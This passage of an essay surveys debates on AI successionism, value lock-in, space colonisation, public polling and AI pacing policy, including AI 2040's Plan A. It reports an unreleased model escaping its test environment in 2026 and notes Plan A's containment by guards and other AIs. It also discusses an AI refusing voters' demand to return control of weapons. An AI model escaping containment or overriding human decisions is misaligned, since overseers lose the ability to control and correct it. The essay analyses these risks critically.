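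Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, is more hopeful about the unaligned AIs that companies might build by accident. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he argues that, on the total view, a future shaped by these AIs might be about as good as one shaped by aligned AIs. A machine could enjoy making paperclips, just as a person enjoys buying an expensive watch. Barnett expects consciousness to be common in sophisticated minds, since octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious even though their last common ancestor was a primitive worm. AIs trained on human writing would also probably absorb many human ideas about what matters.

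Barnett points out that people aren't trying to fill the universe with happiness either. They spend most of their money on themselves and their families, raise animals for meat, and like to keep wild places natural. An AI willing to cover nature reserves with data centres full of happy minds might do better by the total view. Barnett supports alignment mainly because it would protect people who are alive now. He also opposes long delays, because many of those people would die of old age in the meantime.

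Barnett describes people fairly, but a small deliberate effort to create happiness can produce more of it than a large economy does as a by-product. Suppose minds designed for happiness get 1,000 times as much of it from each unit of energy as machines that happen to enjoy their work. A human civilisation that spent 1 per cent of its energy on such minds would create ten times as much happiness as an AI civilisation that spent all its energy on work. In the discussion of his own essay, Christiano also doubted that much valuable experience would arise unless somebody was aiming for it. Nobody knows the real ratio, and some AIs might be altruists too. But to show that the two futures are about equally good, Barnett needs evidence that unaligned AIs would be as likely as people to aim for happiness.

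### If the distrust extends to people

The argument for distrusting alien values may also justify distrusting other humans. In a series of essays published in 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that it doesn't depend on the other party being a machine. It relies on the fact that two things that usually go together are not always found together at extremes. For example, people who own more books tend to read more, but the person who owns the most books may well be a dealer who has read few of them.

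A woman who cares most about beauty and a neighbour who cares most about friendship may agree about how to improve their town, because a pleasant park serves both, but they might disagree completely about how a superintelligence should rearrange a galaxy. If small differences in values ruin a future whenever somebody optimises it hard enough, the woman has reason to fear a galaxy shaped by her neighbour's values as well as one shaped by a machine's. She might even fear the person she will be in thirty years, whose values may differ from hers now. Carlsmith worries that people who reason this way will come to see everyone else as a threat and try to seize the future first.

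People's values at least differ less from one another. Neighbours have similar bodies and needs, and most care about both friendship and beauty, so they would probably find more to like in a galaxy shaped by each other's values than in one full of paperclips. How much more depends on how single-mindedly someone pursues one aim.

People can also share the galaxy. Suppose ten billion people divide the Milky Way's hundred billion star systems equally, and each shapes their ten as they like. If each person's values are satiable as described earlier, with n systems worth 100 × n/(n + 1) points, everyone gets about 91 points out of 100. If value instead rises in proportion to the number of systems, everyone gets a ten-billionth of what they could have had alone and is much more tempted to seize the rest.

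Sharing works only if nobody can take everything. People can live with neighbours whose values they dislike because laws, armies and voters limit what any one person can do. A superintelligence might overcome all those limits, and so might a person who controlled one. Carlsmith's argument is therefore a reason to prevent any human or machine from gaining that much power.

### Ten things to get right

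Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that a future under human control could also lose most of its value. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best that humanity could realistically achieve. A future falls short of this if a 50-50 gamble between that best future and extinction would be better than getting it for certain.

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free, happy and at peace on a restored Earth or beyond it. Even this could hide a serious flaw. People might own conscious digital workers and treat them as software. They might instead give digital minds full voting rights and soon be outvoted, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. They might design minds that feel constant bliss but have no friendships or knowledge, or waste resources on friendship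 and knowledge if only bliss matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill take no side on these choices, but argue that none looks safe on every reasonable moral view and that the inhabitants might never notice their mistake.

If a good future needs ten independent features and has an even chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. How bad those odds are depends on what happens when a feature is missing.

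| Effect of each missing feature | Average value, as a share of the maximum | Chance of at least half the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys all value | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Halves the value | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| Cuts the remaining value by a tenth | 60% | 83% |
| Subtracts a tenth of the maximum | 50% | 62% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill's model multiplies random scores between 0 and 1, one for each feature. With five features, the average future achieves only 3 per cent of the maximum, and even a future better than 999 out of 1,000 others achieves less than half. They compare this with a person whose life goes well in every way except for severe depression, which can spoil everything else. That is a good reason to multiply in some cases, but many people with a serious illness still get great value from their friends and work, so a low score on one feature need not bring the total close to zero.

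Multiplying the scores is wrong if one good can make up for another. A society with less art than another may be about as good if it has more friendship, and then adding the scores makes more sense.

Multiplying the probabilities also gives the wrong answer if the features have a common cause. Suppose there is an even chance that society becomes wise. A wise society gets each feature right 90 per cent of the time, and a foolish one 10 per cent. Each feature still has an even chance of going right, but the chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1 per cent to about 17 per cent.

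Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are everywhere because engineers aimed to build them. A narrow target may be easy to hit if people agree on where it is and want to reach it. But aeroplane designers could see when a machine crashed, whereas people may not be able to tell when they have the wrong theory of happiness.

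*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that scores between 0 and 1 leave out futures that are worse than nothing. Allowing negative scores wouldn't solve the problem, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. A future with miserable inhabitants and cruel rulers could then get a positive score.

The size of the target also depends on whether more is always better. If each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies had its own one-in-1,024 chance of getting everything right, about 20 million would succeed. Someone with satiable values could be delighted with that, but on the total view the other galaxies would still be an immense waste. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that many views that limit value are nearly as demanding as the total view. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe is full of aliens, humanity's contribution may be so small that each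 extra galaxy adds almost as much value as the last.

A future that scores low on this scale could still be far better than today's world, and its people could be entirely happy. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value would feel hollow.

The calculation nevertheless affects what people should work on. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) separates the chance that humanity survives this century from how good the future will be if it does. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent and a future with survivors would achieve 10 per cent of its potential, the expected result is 8 per cent. Removing all risk to survival would raise it to 10 per cent, while doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 16 per cent. This is a reason to focus on improving the future only if people know how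 to do it, and preventing a known danger may be much easier.

### The fastest colonists

Good values might not last if colonists have to compete. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis expected the limits to growth to favour "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, concluded nearly the opposite. He assumed that colonists differ in what they want, that nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled stars, and that whoever arrives first keeps what they find. Under these assumptions, the colonists at the frontier will eventually be those who did whatever kept them there.

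These colonists turn almost everything they can quickly use into new probes. Hanson found that, at the very front, an average of only one probe from each settled star survives to settle another. If more survived, some colonists could give up part of that growth for extra speed and pull ahead.

They also put great effort into making probes tough. If the risk of destruction is the same for every light year, halving that risk reduces the number of probes needed for one survivor to its square root. A journey that would require a trillion ordinary probes would require a million that were twice as tough, or a thousand that were four times as tough.

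Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves most of the thick trunks. Colonists who fall behind hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilisations. They ignore resources that take too long to yield benefits, which might include most starlight. Slower colonists with other values could use what remains. Hanson leaves this possibility mostly for later work, but notes that a second wave would need to travel at about 79 per cent of the first wave's speed to reach half its volume, and at 90 per cent would reach 73 per cent.

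A civilisation that wants happy lives could also be among the fastest to expand. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, imagined a race between "Eudaimonians", who turn star systems into homes for flourishing people, and "Locusts", who only want to expand. He thought the Locusts' advantage would be small. In the earlier example of a galaxy crossed in 10,000 hops, suppose the Eudaimonians spend 1 per cent of their output on happiness at every stop. Each 500-year stop then takes about five years longer, and they finish 50,000 years behind. If they wait to create happy lives until their probes have left, they lose no time.

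*Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, adds that selection has less chance to work if probes fly directly to distant targets. With three generations instead of 10,000, even the Eudaimonians who spend as they go would lose only about 15 years. This weakens Hanson's prediction considerably, though a race to claim whole galaxies could still encourage waste.

Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says that the kind of colonists our descendants become depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. A treaty that divided the stars before the first launch could remove much of the reason to race, but to last, it would have to bind colonists too far away to police.

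### Values that nobody can change

The founders could solve that problem by building the treaty into every probe, but the same method could lock in terrible values for billions of years. Human tyrannies have always depended on officials who might rebel and rulers who eventually died. An AI ruler could make exact copies of itself, check them for errors and replace any whose values changed.

This kind of lock-in could happen without a tyrant. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that the first generation able to fix its values forever might do so before thinking carefully about them. If the rulers of 1700 had been able to do this, many would have made slavery permanent. Bentham's Bulldog fears that this century's moral beliefs could be locked in the same way, which is partly why the essay on handing off decisions insists on AIs that can change their values.

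Keeping values open is also risky, because a society can abandon good values as well as bad ones. Suppose a society has a 2 per cent chance each decade of correcting a grave injustice and, once it has done so, a 1 per cent chance each decade of bringing it back. In the very long run, it will be free of the injustice two thirds of the time. Permanently locking in its present values would do better only if they were more than two-thirds likely to be right already. Even then, waiting might be wiser, since a society can lock in its values later but can't undo a lock-in that works.

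### Futures worse than extinction

A permanent tyranny over miserable subjects would be worse than an empty universe, which would contain neither joy nor pain. Machines could cause suffering on a much larger scale without any cruel intent.

In 2017, Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor described how a superintelligence might create minds that suffer. Pain seems to have evolved because it steers animals away from harm. A superintelligence that built huge numbers of smaller minds to do its work might give them something like pain if that was the most efficient way to control them. If it didn't care about suffering, it would have no reason to look for a kinder design. The danger depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If suffering requires a rich sense of self, ordinary worker programs might feel nothing.

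Human control wouldn't rule out mass suffering. Farms already raise tens of billions of animals a year, many in miserable conditions, because people want cheap meat. Owners of conscious software might treat it no better, and could copy it far faster than farmers can breed chickens.

If humanity went extinct, any civilisations that arose elsewhere could still eventually settle the galaxies it never reached. Machines that expanded without creating anything of value would prevent this by occupying those galaxies themselves. A reader of Christiano's essay remarked that if valuable alien life could probably exist in the region such machines would fill, releasing them would be much worse than humanity destroying itself in a nuclear war.

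How much these possibilities count against a machine galaxy depends on how people weigh suffering. Suppose the galaxy would contain either great happiness or an equal amount of suffering. Someone who weighs the two equally would think it better on average than an empty galaxy if happiness was the more likely outcome. Someone who thinks suffering counts ten times as much would want happiness to be more than ten times as likely.

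The worst machines might be those with nearly human values. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips might kill everyone, but it would have little reason to keep people alive in pain. One that had learned to value human survival, but not how people felt, might never let them die, however much they suffered.

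## Who decides, and how fast to go

Most of the people who would have to live with a superintelligence have had no say in whether anyone builds one, though pollsters have begun to ask Americans for their views. For the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a polling firm surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, that proponents expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks.

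Thirty per cent of the Americans surveyed said nobody should ever develop superintelligence, and about 34 per cent said developers should wait until it is safe and controllable. Only 16 per cent wanted development to continue at the normal pace of business or faster. Yet 56 per cent thought space exploration and colonisation were a good reason to build it, and 67 per cent said the same about solving all major scientific challenges. Many Americans apparently share the successionists' hopes for science and space without wanting to rush its development.

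The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and some of its questions were confusing. Asked whether possible human extinction was a good or bad reason not to build superhuman AI, 66 per cent said good and 23 per cent said bad. Some of the 23 per cent probably meant that extinction would be bad. People who work in AI favoured heavy regulation most, but 52 per cent of them supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both.

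The answers a survey offers also affect its results. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports an older survey in which support for preventing superintelligence altogether was about twice as high as the institute's 30 per cent. The institute's respondents could choose to wait for proof of safety instead. Surveys about AI in general have less dramatic results. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found mixed views among 2,519 American adults in October 2025, while Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement.

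None of these results measures how many people want machines to replace humanity. Torres's claim that almost all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by digital minds is rhetoric rather than a count. The 16 per cent who would let companies carry on are also a poor guide to that number, since someone can want superhuman AI to cure diseases without wanting it to rule.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how 2,507 people in Britain and the United States think about extinction. They described a world without a catastrophe, one where a catastrophe kills 80 per cent of people, and one where it kills everyone. Most participants saw a bigger difference between the first two than between the last two. But when the researchers said that any survivors would go on to a very long future, better than today in every conceivable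 way, most saw a bigger difference between the last two. People seem to care about a very good distant future when someone describes it to them, but the future in the experiment belonged to humans, so the result doesn't support replacing them with machines.

### What a poll can settle

A poll can show that a company lacks the public's consent, but it can't show whether superintelligence is safe, any more than a vote can show whether a bridge will hold. American adults also can't speak for the 96 per cent of humanity who live elsewhere, or for future generations.

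If people now waited to build a superintelligence, some would die whom it could have saved. But later generations could still choose to build one, whereas they couldn't undo one that had taken over.

OpenAI wrote in an early statement, *Governance of superintelligence*, that people around the world should democratically decide the limits on AI, but admitted that it didn't yet know how to arrange this. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed many AI researchers, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that people protest against data centres because they see no other way to influence the technology. She also recalled an AI insider who, referring to humans, asked, "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" Sun doesn't think most people in AI companies agree with him, but she worries that influential people do.

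She added that the industry misjudges what others want. Many Americans want to work, she said, and fewer people want to live for ever than engineers expect. The institute's poll gives her some support. In it, 83 per cent of respondents said that curing diseases was a good reason to build expert-level AI, but only 58 per cent said that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build superhuman AI.

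### Five policies

| Policy | How it works | What it assumes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted competition | Companies build what they can sell, and rivals limit one another's power | People can fix mistakes afterwards | One mistake is permanent, or one company leaves its rivals behind |
| Defence first | Governments, donors and companies speed up technology that protects people | Defence can keep up with attack | Dangerous AI arrives before the defences |
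| Pacing | Laws make developers test their systems, admit inspectors and wait between models | Extra time makes the next model safer | The waits are too short, or foreign rivals ignore them |
| Prohibition until safe | Nobody may build superintelligence until scientists and the public are satisfied | People can judge its safety before it exists | Scientists never agree, or someone builds it secretly |
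| Permanent ban | Nobody may ever build superintelligence | Enforcement can outlast every improvement in computing | A single breach, in any century |

Marc Andreessen makes the moral case for unrestricted competition in his manifesto. He argues that slowing AI lets people die whom AI could have saved, and that this is a form of murder. But anyone who counts those deaths should also count the people a reckless launch might kill.

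Richard Sutton defends competition on political grounds. At a conference in Edmonton in 2025, he compared calls to control AI with censorship, tariffs and economic sanctions, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. He thinks fear drives them all, and prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. He admitted that humans are often bad at this. Strangers who cooperate usually rely on courts and police, so even his alternative may need some central control. Fear can also be justified, as when someone sees smoke in a theatre.

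#### Defence first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in 2023 as an alternative to e/acc. The "d" stands mainly for defence. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software with mathematical proofs of its security. He also wants to spread these tools widely, so people don't have to rely on one powerful protector.

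D/acc is the easiest of these policies to begin, because nobody needs an international agreement to install an air filter. But defenders often have to protect everything, because an attacker needs only one opening. If a hospital network has 1,000 programs and each is 99.9 per cent likely to be secure, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one isn't. A superintelligence might also find kinds of attack that nobody had thought to defend against.

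Buterin partly accepts this. In January 2025 he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would run only while they received weekly approval from three international bodies. Governments would have to install the system in advance, and each body would hold enormous power over the world economy.

#### Pacing

Dario Amodei proposes slowing the leading companies without stopping them. In September 2026 he called for placing evaluators inside each company with access similar to an employee's, having industry and democratic governments control the pace together, and cooperating with China on safety while continuing to limit chip exports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests writing much of this into American law.

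Under the proposal described in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before training a new model and before using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could block a dangerous release. The proposal would also limit how fast companies could use AI to build its own successors. Amodei wants them to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model this way, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

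A speed limit could matter a great deal if progress were accelerating. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes a year to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without a limit, any number of generations would arrive within two years. With a 90-day wait after each, no more than about four could arrive in a year. But the rule wouldn't limit how much more capable each generation was, and companies could respond by making each one a bigger improvement on the last.

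Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also hopes to start a "race to the top", so when someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in that practice.

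In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls this a "cool dynamic" but objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. Anthropic's success encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. If even the most careful company isn't careful enough, getting the others to copy it won't solve the problem.

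#### Prohibition and permanent bans

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

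The conditions put the burden of proof on the people who want to take the risk, as with new medicines. But nobody can safely try a superintelligence on a small scale first, the way a drug company tries a medicine on a few volunteers. If scientists couldn't agree without testing one, the temporary prohibition would become permanent. Governments would also need to decide which systems count as superintelligence. They could limit the computing power used in training, which is fairly easy to measure, but better algorithms would steadily make that limit less useful.

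A permanent ban on superintelligence avoids the problem of deciding when an AI is safe. It would still allow AI for narrower jobs, such as designing drugs, so people would keep some of the benefits. But it would have to survive changes of government, wars and cheaper chips. If it had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. A ban that eventually collapsed could still be worthwhile, because a century might be long enough to learn how to build superintelligence safely, provided people did that research while the ban lasted.

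### AI 2040

The most detailed plan for combining these policies is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. They call it Plan A and present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, and the plan delays it until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The main steps are:

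1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that each side can inspect.
2. In the early 2030s, companies train better AIs in these centres, under a limit on capability that both countries raise together.
3. In the mid-2030s, they stop at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. Guards, other AIs and slow network connections keep the systems from escaping while they work on alignment.
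4. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give them final authority over matters such as nuclear weapons. Human governments still decide ordinary policy.
5. The AIs develop superintelligence and help people plan the settlement of space.

The plan doesn't require the two countries to trust each other. Its designers estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of all chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. They think China would agree partly because it is behind and would prefer an enforced tie. They argue against waiting for fifty years because arms treaties tend to collapse, hidden projects keep working, and cheaper technology would eventually let small groups train dangerous AIs.

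The politics may be harder than the inspections. A reader of the announcement doubted that American leaders would accept the forecasters' view of AI by 2028. If they did, he thought they would probably take over the AI companies rather than leave superintelligence in private hands. The plan also depends on politicians resisting the temptation to use genius-level AIs against their opponents. Its designers hope that trustworthy AI advisers will help voters and leaders choose well, but people would first have to agree on which advisers to trust.

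#### The handover in Plan A

Critics object most strongly to the fourth step. Teslo sees *AI 2040* as the most concrete account of a future in which humanity survives but gives up control. Torres describes it as handing over "*all the power*", which overstates the plan because elected leaders would still set taxes, run schools and make most other decisions. In Alexander's example, an AI that controlled the missiles would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup.

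But whoever can overrule a government on weapons has the last word in any serious conflict. Suppose a large majority later voted to take the missiles back. If the AI could refuse, it would be sovereign over the voters. If it had to comply, a demagogue who won an election could regain the weapons that the handover was supposed to keep from him. A slow procedure, such as two votes ten years apart, could reduce the danger, but the designers would still have to choose between letting people reverse the handover and protecting them from their own decisions.

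In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, a co-author went further than Alexander's summary, writing that by the time people are dividing up space, "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs". He conceded that making AIs good enough at philosophy may be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. The plan therefore gives much more detail on how to delay superintelligence than on how to know when to trust it.

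### The long reflection

William MacAskill and Toby Ord have suggested that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and then work out what it values before doing anything irreversible. They call this second stage the long reflection. It might last centuries or much longer, and people would live ordinary lives while moral arguments continued.

Ten thousand years of reflection would put only about 30,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies beyond reach. People alive today might die before ageing is cured, but Plan A aims to have the cure before anyone needs to make decisions about distant galaxies.

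Robin Hanson objects that a long reflection would need something like a world government to stop people from acting on their own conclusions. One group that launched probes early could claim much of the universe while everyone else was still deliberating. A government strong enough to prevent this might also decide which ideas people could discuss. People could be freer to live and argue as they liked if the government controlled only launches and a few dangerous technologies.

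### Sharing out space

Thinking for longer may not produce agreement, so some people propose dividing space instead. Bentham's Bulldog considers one such compromise. Humans could ask for much more than the solar system. If they kept the entire Milky Way and left more distant regions to serve other values, a supporter of the total view would give up only one reachable galaxy in 20 billion.

The agreement would have to hold across enormous distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* imagines that Earl fills part of space with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, as his side of a trade with Andy. If Andy cheats, Earl may already have kept his promise for two million years, and Andy's other partners may take even longer to hear about the cheating. One solution, which *AI 2040* also mentions, is to set rules for every probe before it leaves. A superintelligent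 guard on board could enforce them wherever the probe went, but any mistakes in the rules could be locked in.

The division also has to be fair. *AI 2040* lets people buy and sell rights to galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that this would turn today's differences in wealth into permanent differences in control of the universe, even though everyone would be rich by present standards. An equal division would give each person now alive about two galaxies, but people who needed money might sell theirs cheaply before they understood what they were giving up. A ban on sales for the first few centuries would help prevent this.

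*On owning galaxies* rejects the whole discussion, arguing that it takes a huge lack of imagination to expect property rights to survive superintelligence. Property rights depend on enforcement, and a superintelligence that didn't care about human claims could ignore them. But aligned AIs might enforce those claims very well. A treaty about space can therefore settle disputes between people who already control powerful AIs, but it can't protect people from AIs they don't control.

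### What companies and governments did in 2026

The AI companies had often said that competition left them little room to slow down. In August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated test environment, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the main pause lasted two weeks and the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, the company began to release GPT-6 Astra.

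*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though they might find it hard to agree. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next large model from November until January at the earliest. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft, and no incident had prompted the delay. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans.

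Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from work on its models' abilities to work on safety, and began moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued, so the company expects to recover some of the lost time.

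Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing its existing products on schedule. It did disclose the delay in the prospectus it filed in October for its stock-market listing. Tech Trenches treats this as a sign that the announcement was old news, but concedes that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

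Under the waiting rule, with the same 20 per cent launch risk and 1 per cent yearly death rate as before, a six-week delay to superintelligence is worthwhile for people now alive if it cuts the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point. That seems achievable if the time goes into safety work and rivals don't use it to overtake. These delays are evidence against the claim that competition makes any slowing impossible. But each company chose when to restart, and neither had to hold back long enough to lose its place in the race, so a pause of several years would be much harder to sustain.

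Governments took smaller steps. On 25 September the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel between the two countries for reporting AI incidents, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. Four days later President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty. Amodei welcomed both steps but argues that only legislation can make every company comply.

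The channel with China could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either may build. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and took nine more years to agree to limit their long-range missiles. Under Plan A, the United States and China would have to go from a hotline to inspecting each other's data centres in less than four years.
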